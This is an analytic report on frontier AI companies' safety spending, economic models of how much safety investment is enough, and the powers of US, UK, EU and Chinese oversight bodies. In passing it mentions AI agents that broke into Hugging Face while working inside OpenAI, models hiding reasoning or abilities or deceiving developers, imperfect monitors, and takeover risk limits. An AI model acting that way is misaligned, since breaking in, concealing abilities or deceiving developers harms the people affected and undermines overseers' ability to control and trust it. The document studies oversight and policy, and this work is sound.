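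Safety experiments would mostly fall within that remainder, and the method cannot separate them out. Outsiders can use a released model as a starting point for estimating its training cost, but they cannot do the same for many small experiments on whether a model hides its reasoning unless the company describes them.

The OpenAI estimate also shows that the share spent on safety depends heavily on which total is used. If OpenAI had spent $50 million on computing for safety experiments in 2024, that would have been about 10 per cent of its spending on final training runs, but 1 per cent of its spending on research computing and even less of its spending on all computing, which includes running models for customers.

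With no independent estimate, people have relied on what companies announce. The best-known announcement came in July 2023, when OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research* notes that the team disbanded soon after its founder, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the company. This happened in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned at the same time and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

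OpenAI broke up other safety-focused teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. When the *New Yorker* asked Altman why so many safety researchers had left, he said his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety.

The pledge also applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company has bought far more since. If a company sets aside a fifth of its computing power and its total then grows tenfold, the amount set aside becomes 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI could have kept the pledge in full and still ended the four years with only a small share of its computing power going to safety.

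In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that work uses, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not pass the extra cost on to customers. This figure differs from the 20 per cent that OpenAI pledged in 2023, which was a share of the company's computing power, because it applies only to the work that the system monitors. If that work uses a tenth of OpenAI's chips, monitoring takes the equivalent of 2 per cent of the total.

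Monitoring is valuable for catching agents that are misbehaving today, but it is not research, and people cannot learn from monitoring alone how to train an agent that behaves well. Its cost also grows with the amount of risky work. A company that runs twice as many agents under the same system will spend about twice as much on monitoring, so its safety spending will rise because it is doing more dangerous things.

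In September, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). This figure is the amount moved, so safety work's total share depends on how much it had before. The total would now be 7 to 12 per cent if it started at 2 per cent, or 15 to 20 per cent if it started at 10 per cent.

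It also does not show how much went to research. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman wrote that the computing power OpenAI had moved went to both its new monitoring systems and alignment research, but he gave no proportions. If OpenAI's total computing power stayed the same and the monitoring systems covered a quarter of it, a 20 per cent overhead on that quarter would use 5 per cent of the total, the bottom of Chen's range. If they covered half, the overhead would use 10 per cent, the top of the range. Monitoring alone could therefore account for most of the shift.

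Some of the new spending makes up for earlier neglect, and a large increase is easier to achieve from a low starting point. Chen said that OpenAI now monitors all its training runs as well as its deployed models. According to Newsroom America, the *New York Times* had reported that employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring models properly during training.

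### Staff

Outsiders usually count safety staff from job titles, professional profiles, team pages and the author lists of papers. This method is easy and works even for companies that disclose nothing. But it misses people who keep no public profile, and a title such as "research engineer" does not show what someone works on. Many engineers also divide their time, and a head count either overstates or omits the work of someone who spends one day a week on safety.

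In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson makes a rough estimate of AI companies' safety staffing, concluding that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Large airliners on that route seat roughly 250 to 400 passengers, so her estimate suggests a few hundred people.

Olson also writes that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Part of that contrast comes from comparing staff with a budget that also covers computing and infrastructure, which made up about half of Anthropic's operating costs in early 2026. Almost any group of employees looks small next to the whole budget. Comparing safety researchers with other researchers would be fairer, though it might still show a large imbalance.

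A broader definition of safety work suggests a much larger workforce. In November 2025 CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that about 60 research teams at Anthropic were working to identify threats, build safeguards and study the technology's economic effects. If each team had five members, which is a guess, Anthropic alone would have had 300 such people, enough to fill Olson's aeroplane. Some of their work, such as a study of unemployment, would not count as safety work under a narrow definition. Without a list of who is included in each figure, neither can be used to refute the other.

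Both figures also predate this autumn's reassignments. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for users. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes the additional group as technical employees too. Mathur lists their new work as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, but gives no breakdown. If most of them went to security, a narrow count that excludes security would hardly change.

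The announcement is still better evidence than a new budget line would be, because experienced engineers are scarce and moving them to safety means losing their work on training, whereas relabelling a budget requires no such sacrifice. But like Chen's figure, it describes a change, and the resulting safety share depends on the size of the company. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff and moves another 100 across. Its safety share rises from 20 to 30 per cent if it employs 1,000 people, and from 4 to 6 per cent if it employs 5,000. It would also matter whether the 100 stay in safety once the next training run begins.

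OpenAI has been less specific about safety staffing. According to Newsroom America, Chen described clearer communication and faster handoffs between its research and security teams, but these changes do not imply that more people work on safety.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse guide to how much work gets done. OpenAI reported in September that its AI agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). Suppose Corvane has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on safety, and its agents also average 3.1 workdays for every human one. In one day its people do 1,000 workdays and its agents 3,100. If the safety researchers get only one agent workday each, they account for 200 of the 4,100 workdays, so safety has 10 per cent of the staff but does about 5 per cent of the work. This estimate is crude, because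 an agent's workday may be worth less than a person's, but it shows that a company can keep its safety headcount steady while safety's share of the work falls.

### Publications

Published research is the only one of these measures that anyone can check without the company's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The analysis used a Google language model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety research changed over time.

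The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The fall may reflect what Anthropic posts and where, more than a change in its research. Anthropic publishes many of its safety results only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis did not include. It has also started to write much more about products such as its coding tool, and extra product posts lower the safety share even if the amount of safety research stays the same.

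The method has weaknesses. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so relabelling one post can change a year's safety share by around 17 percentage points. The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Rounding also discards information, because ten posts that each have a 40 per cent chance of being about safety count as no safety posts. Titles can also mislead, as "Weak-to-strong generalization", a 2023 OpenAI paper, does not mention safety in its title but is about how people might supervise models smarter than themselves.

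A larger problem is that companies choose what to publish. They keep most research that improves their leading models secret because competitors would use it, but they can share much of their safety research at little commercial cost. This makes safety look like a larger part of their work than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its leading language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also relays accounts from safety researchers there who find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. If they are right, some of the company's safety work is missing from the index.

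Each post or paper also counts once, whether it took two people a week or thirty people a year. Weighting papers by the number of authors would help a little. But even a perfect classification would show only the share of published work that is about safety, which is a weak guide to how a company divides its chips and staff.

### What a company would have to disclose

Someone who wanted to check a company's safety share would need more than one percentage. The company would have to publish:

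- a definition of safety that says whether it includes instruction training, security, monitoring and moderation, with a separate amount for each;
- those amounts in money, in chip-hours and in full-time staff, because a company can be generous with one and mean with another;
- the totals for the whole company and for research and development over the same period;
- the same figures for earlier periods under the same definition, so that a reorganisation cannot pass for an increase;
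- the rule it uses to divide work that serves both safety and the product.

With these figures, anyone could calculate both a narrow and a broad share and argue about which matters. Chen's statement would have been far more informative if he had said, for example, that safety work used 4 per cent of OpenAI's chip-hours in June and 11 per cent in September, and that monitoring accounted for 5 of the 7 added percentage points.

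Someone outside the company would also have to test the figures. An auditor could check the reported spending against the company's accounts and the staff numbers against its payroll. The auditor could check computing power against the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, which normally show what ran and for how long. The auditor could then sample the jobs that the company labels as safety work and ask the people who ran them what they were for. Embedded evaluators could do this too if their agreements gave them access to these records, which OpenAI's agreements do not guarantee.

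Companies can reasonably object to publishing exact chip-hours, which could help a competitor work out how large the next model will be and when it will arrive. A company could instead publish percentages and show the underlying totals only to the auditor. It could also delay publication by six months, by which time the model would often be out.

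## How much safety investment would be enough

A safety share of 2 per cent could be far too low or more than enough, depending on how dangerous the technology is and what the money buys. Economists have tried to estimate both by asking what people would pay to avoid the danger and by modelling what a company gains from moving more of its computing power to safety. Another approach is to borrow a standard from an older hazardous industry.

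### What people would pay to avoid the danger

US agencies that write safety rules value a statistical life at about $10 million, a figure meant for pricing small changes in risk. A measure that lowers everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 is worth about $1,000 a person, because 10,000 people paying $1,000 each would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this price to the possibility that AI kills everyone. If the chance is 1 per cent, removing it is worth

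0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 a person.

The sum of $100,000 per person exceeds a full year of US output, which is about $85,000 per person. Paid over 20 years, it would come to $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of output. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in lost activity, though he doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

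The calculation ignores future generations, which would raise the figure. It also assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones builds a model to relax that second assumption. People spend a share x of their income on safety each year for ten years, consume the rest, and face the danger once at the end. The risk that remains is

R × [(1 − f) + f × e^(−kx)]

R is the risk with no spending, which Jones puts at 1 per cent. The fraction of that risk that spending can remove, f, is one half. The effectiveness of spending, k, is about 6.9, so a full year's GDP, spread over the decade, would remove half of the removable risk. The formula assumes diminishing returns. The first 1 per cent of GDP a year removes about 7 per cent of the removable risk, and each further 1 per cent removes about 7 per cent of what is left.

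The best share is the one at which a little more safety is worth exactly the consumption it costs:

e^(kx) = k × f × R × V × (1 − x)²

V is the value of a person's remaining life, which Jones puts at about 122 years of consumption after allowing for the ten-year wait. The last term reflects that giving up consumption hurts more when people have less of it.

At these baseline values, Jones finds a best share of 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The best share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of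 the simulations and zero in 33 per cent.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million price. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. At that price, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000, so the supposedly best programme costs about four times what it is worth. The equation in the March 2025 version of the paper appears to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. Counting all ten years of cost divides the right-hand side by 10, and the best share at baseline drops to zero.

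The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The middle column solves Jones's equation as he wrote it, and the right-hand column includes all ten years' costs. Jones reports only the middle column's results for the baseline and for a risk of 0.1 per cent. The other results follow from the equation, with his remaining values unchanged.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years' costs |
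|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| Spending ten times less effective | 0 | 0 |
| Spending ten times more effective | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Risk of 10%, spending ten times less effective | 43.5% | 0 |
| Risk of 10%, spending ten times more effective | 8.5% | 5.2% |

A tenfold change in the assumed risk can change the amount worth spending on safety from nothing to a large part of the economy. Better value for money does not always justify a bigger budget, because once a cheap programme has removed most of the removable risk, further spending can reduce it only slightly.

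People disagree about the risk by enough to change how much spending they would support. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can accept all of Jones's other baseline values and still conclude that society should spend nothing on reducing it.

The effectiveness of spending is even less certain. Jones had no measurements of it, so his simulations cover almost the whole possible range. One reason for doubt is the shortage of able researchers. One per cent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than eight times Anthropic's operating costs at the early 2026 rate. If the field has about 400 safety researchers, in line with Olson's rough estimate, each would have over $700 million a year to spend. Most of the money would have to go on chips,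 security, monitoring and training new people, and nobody knows whether this spending would reduce risk at the rate Jones assumes.

*why we need more shovel ready ai notkilleveryoneism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that more money would attract talented people, because they follow large, exciting projects, and that a well-funded field would run short of good project proposals written in advance rather than people. If so, money spent now on planning research projects could make later spending more effective.

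Hiring can also move expertise around without adding to it. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of US professors in economics, philosophy and political science. He names Jones among several economists who recently left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, and worries that experts who join the companies will be less able to criticise them.

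### What extra computing power buys

A standard set as a share of GDP applies to a whole society and does not show how one company should divide its computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that choice over the 18 months between when AI can do all of a company's coding and when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The company starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. If it keeps these shares throughout, the chance of permanently losing control of AI in the model is 75 per cent.

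The danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The speed of learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, s:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

At the starting safety share of 5 per cent, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company also learns from studying models already in use. The other half comes from dedicated computing power, which has steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and doubling the speed of learning takes a share of 45 per cent.

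Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models. Gan limits the customers' loss to 11.5 per cent of the service they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If all the extra computing power comes from customers, safety's share can rise to a constant 14.8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

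Doing the safety work earlier achieves more for the same loss of service. In the best version Gan found without slowing capability research, safety's share of the company's computing power starts at more than a third and returns to 5 per cent halfway along the model's capability scale. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51 per cent. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less early on because the AI models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

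If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent, the approach lowers it to 2.6. The relative reduction is similar in each case, but the approach takes 24 percentage points off a 75 per cent risk and only 2.4 off a 5 per cent risk. Two people who agree entirely about how safety research works could therefore disagree tenfold about how many percentage points of risk the customers' sacrifice removes.

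These probabilities rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, and assumed the starting shares. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, which would be roughly 4 per cent of its total computing power if research used 70 per cent of its chips. Gan derived the effectiveness of safety research from the same example, in which strict risk limits lower the chance of catastrophe to around 40 per cent. He treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. He acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive.

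The results depend heavily on that choice. If the underlying dangers are unchanged and safety research is a quarter as productive, the original 5 per cent safety share gives much less protection, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9 per cent. Raising the share to 14.5 per cent lowers that chance only to 96.8 per cent, whereas the same increase at baseline productivity lowers it by 17 percentage points.

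Gan also tests the objection that safety research makes AI more capable. Better ways to make an AI follow instructions, for example, can also make it more useful for research. He assumes that computing power used for safety speeds up capability a fifth as much as the same amount used for capability research. With the safety share at 14.5 per cent, this raises the risk only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 per cent. Faster progress leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, but it also shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. However, Gan's model includes only one company and represents its rivals with a fixed deadline, so it cannot show what would happen if competitors copied the advances and sped up too.

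Whether the computing power should come from capability research or from customers also depends on how much each uses now. In the model, slowing capability research sacrifices less than cutting service when the research uses more than 64 per cent of the total, whatever customers could do with the chips later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in early 2026 went on something other than paying customers. If all of that went to capability research, the model implies that Anthropic should slow the research before it cuts service. But the figure also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

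### Minimum shares

A regulator could avoid some of this modelling by setting a minimum for safety investment. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to outside nonprofits.

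The AI Futures Project offers these figures as examples and expects to adjust them. It did not derive the 25 per cent from an estimate of how much safety research is needed. Most of the slowdown would come from cutting capability research to 5 per cent, so if the risk fell under such a rule, it would be hard to tell how much the safety work had contributed.

A minimum also gives companies a reason to relabel capability research as safety. Lifland and colleagues think a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart, because most research mixes them and the company knows far more about its own work. They would instead require companies to publish the code and results of all research funded from the safety share. A company that used this money for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

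This protection could make the research less useful. Companies that have to publish their code may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, and the findings may then not apply to their most advanced models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let outside auditors approve exceptions. They would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent of computing power, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it once the rules worked. They assume that even at 25 per cent, the safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent used directly for capability research. Gan also assumes this one-fifth ratio.

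Some policy researchers would not impose such a shift yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research and encouraging companies to move resources to safer work only after they cross one. The researchers are not certain that the benefits of slowing development outweigh the costs, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. In their view, the right minimum today could be zero, provided that governments prepare to act later.

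### Standards from other industries

Aviation, nuclear power and medicines have longer safety records than AI, but their safety spending can't easily be used to set a target share for AI, because much of it is also spending on the product. A nuclear plant's containment building is both a safety measure and part of the plant, and a clinical trial tests both whether a drug works and whether it harms people. As with Corvane, the share depends on what counts as safety spending.

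The risk that regulators accept is easier to compare. According to Lifland and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. For AI, they discuss limiting each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover to about 1 per cent a month. Per hour, that is about 14,000 times the aviation limit. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 42 per cent. Lifland and colleagues call their limit "enormously high", but think even that might be extremely difficult to meet while AI is changing so fast.

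Aircraft designers can make failure very unlikely by duplicating critical systems. If two systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each system's failure rate against long records of how parts behave, and can use different designs to keep failures independent. AI companies have no such records for loss of control and no such way to keep failures independent. If an AI model also fails once in 32,000 hours, and a monitor that resembles it misses half of those failures, the combined system fails about once in 64,000 hours. Money spent on the monitor then reduces risk much less than money spent on a second aircraft system.

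The comparison with medicines has a different weakness. A drug company can test a treatment on a small group, stop if people fall ill, and withdraw the drug if problems appear later. Spending on trials is valuable partly because a failed trial usually does limited harm. An AI company can similarly limit access to a new model, but it could not reverse a permanent loss of control.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on what people get in return. In slides from November, Jones (2025) considers a case where AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. If extra consumption loses its value only slowly as people get richer, standard economic analysis implies accepting a 33 per cent risk. If it loses its value faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2 per cent or less, because people value more years of life above more consumption. But if AI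 also halved death rates from disease, the acceptable risk in this second case would rise to about 25 per cent. People would still have good reason to spend on safety, since longer and richer lives are worth more to protect.

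## What government bodies can see and stop

A limit on risk, or a minimum share of resources for safety, only matters if someone outside the company can check it and act when the company falls short. For frontier models, this is mainly the job of CAISI in the United States, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and, in China, several agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. CAISI and UK AISI have skilled testers but cannot compel a company to do anything. The EU AI Office and the CAC have legal powers, but the AI Office could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and the CAC has used its powers mainly on content and misuse.

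| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Chinese authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it borrowed | Just under $90 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget | Part of several agencies' budgets |
| **Staff** | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025, for all its AI work | Spread across agencies |
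| **Legal right to information** | None | None | Yes, from providers of general-purpose models | Yes, from providers of public services |
| **Access before release** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Providers must notify it of the largest models, but it does not routinely test them first | Many public services need a security assessment and registration |
| **Power to block or fine** | None, though its parent department controls exports | None | Can restrict or recall a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Can suspend a service and impose penalties under several laws |
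| **Enforcement so far** | None of its own | None | Powers date from 2 August 2026 | Frequent, mostly over content and misuse |

The American and British funding figures are based on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The EU AI Office's headcount is not comparable with theirs, because the office also promotes AI and supervises other parts of the AI Act.

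### CAISI's budget

CAISI's funding is usually quoted as $10 million a year. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the wording, which directs "up to" $10 million of this through CAISI. CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

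The Trump administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI's share of them would rise from 1.3 to 3.8 per cent while the laboratories it works with shrank. Some of the increase would pay for things other than oversight. The stated aims include testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

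The proposals near $100 million come from Congress. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would authorise $100 million for CAISI in each of fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriations bill. The draft would also let CAISI charge large AI developers and licensed auditors fees up to the cost of its work, and pay specialists as much as the vice president earns. Its provisions for CAISI would lapse three years after becoming law.

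A much smaller proposal has moved forward. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, to put CAISI into law. The bill provides $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources blame a procedural rule that caps the amount at $20 million. Few people in the debate defend the present budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", since the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 20 other organisations, including the software company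 Workday and a software trade association, asked House appropriators for an increase.

Congress had not provided one by the start of December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for CAISI. The government is running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's spending. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte still hopes to pass the larger bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

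More money would not by itself make CAISI independent. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so the public can no longer read them. By October the agency had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move was meant to bring them closer to decisions about AI, and it may give them more influence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that the new reporting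 lines had raised concerns about its independence.

### How the US government stopped a model

CAISI cannot block a model, but in June the Commerce Department effectively blocked two. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals on its staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic shut off access for every user to ensure it complied, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

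The US government can therefore take a frontier model off the market within days, without any new law. It is unclear whether this counts as oversight, because export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls. A model that deceives its American developers poses no diversion risk. The order also left Anthropic free to keep training the models and using them internally with American staff.

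CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence. The outcome depended on who prevailed among competing presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. People with technical knowledge had no power to act, and the decision-makers published no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance.

One remedy is to give the government a stopping power designed for AI and tied to evidence. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in June, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI. But "imminent" is hard to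 prove, because an official who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may be unable to show that disaster is near before it happens.

Other proposals deliberately withhold the power to regulate or enforce. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Young and Cantwell, 2026), a bipartisan Senate bill, would put CAISI into law but limit its assessments to public or voluntarily provided information and give its director no new enforcement authority. House Republicans have proposed a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could recommend changes but not regulate, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. It would resemble the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes but cannot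 order changes. The NTSB's recommendations carry weight partly because another agency can turn them into binding rules, and the US has no such agency for AI.

The administration has set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force's charter asks for better responses to incidents under existing authorities, so the force might not propose new ones.

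### The EU's powers since August

The EU AI Act gives the EU AI Office the widest legal powers over frontier models of any body outside China. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

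Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the EU AI Office. It can demand documents, and fine a provider that sends incomplete or misleading ones. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's early 2026 revenue, a 3 per cent fine would be almost $1 billion.

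These powers have a gap before a model's release, the stage that worries many safety researchers most. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Providers that plan to sell a model in Europe must also manage its risks during development, but the EU AI Office would have little power over a model kept inside a California laboratory.

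Four months is too short to judge the office by its enforcement record. The EU opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A similar delay would be a serious weakness in AI enforcement, since a company may replace the model several times before the case ends. Requests for documents may therefore be more useful than fines, because the office can make them while a model is still current.

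### China

China already requires a check before release, which Western governments are debating, though its reasons are mostly different. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials can inspect the service, demand explanations of its training data and algorithms, and suspend it if the company refuses to correct a problem.

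The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, and in the first months of a campaign against AI misuse that spring it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. These counts are weak evidence about oversight of frontier models. The assessments focus heavily on political content, discrimination, privacy and copyright, and many of the 3,500 products were small apps, such as tools for undressing people in photographs. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally without falling under the rules.

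### US state laws

With federal legislation stalled, states have written the only American laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The large companies must disclose how far they used outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit.

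New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Anthropic has also backed a bill on frontier AI in Illinois.

The California law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in early 2026. Such a fine can hardly deter a large company financially, although the company might lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken the law. The Great American AI Act draft copies many of California's definitions and deadlines but counts each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation, so a breach lasting 100 days could cost $100 million.

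The draft would also add the audits that California's law lacks. CAISI would license independent verification organisations to check whether developers comply and whether their precautions are adequate. The draft's test for adequate precautions is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimates of that risk differ so widely that two auditors could apply the test honestly and disagree. CAISI could refer problems to the attorney general, but Transformer notes that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

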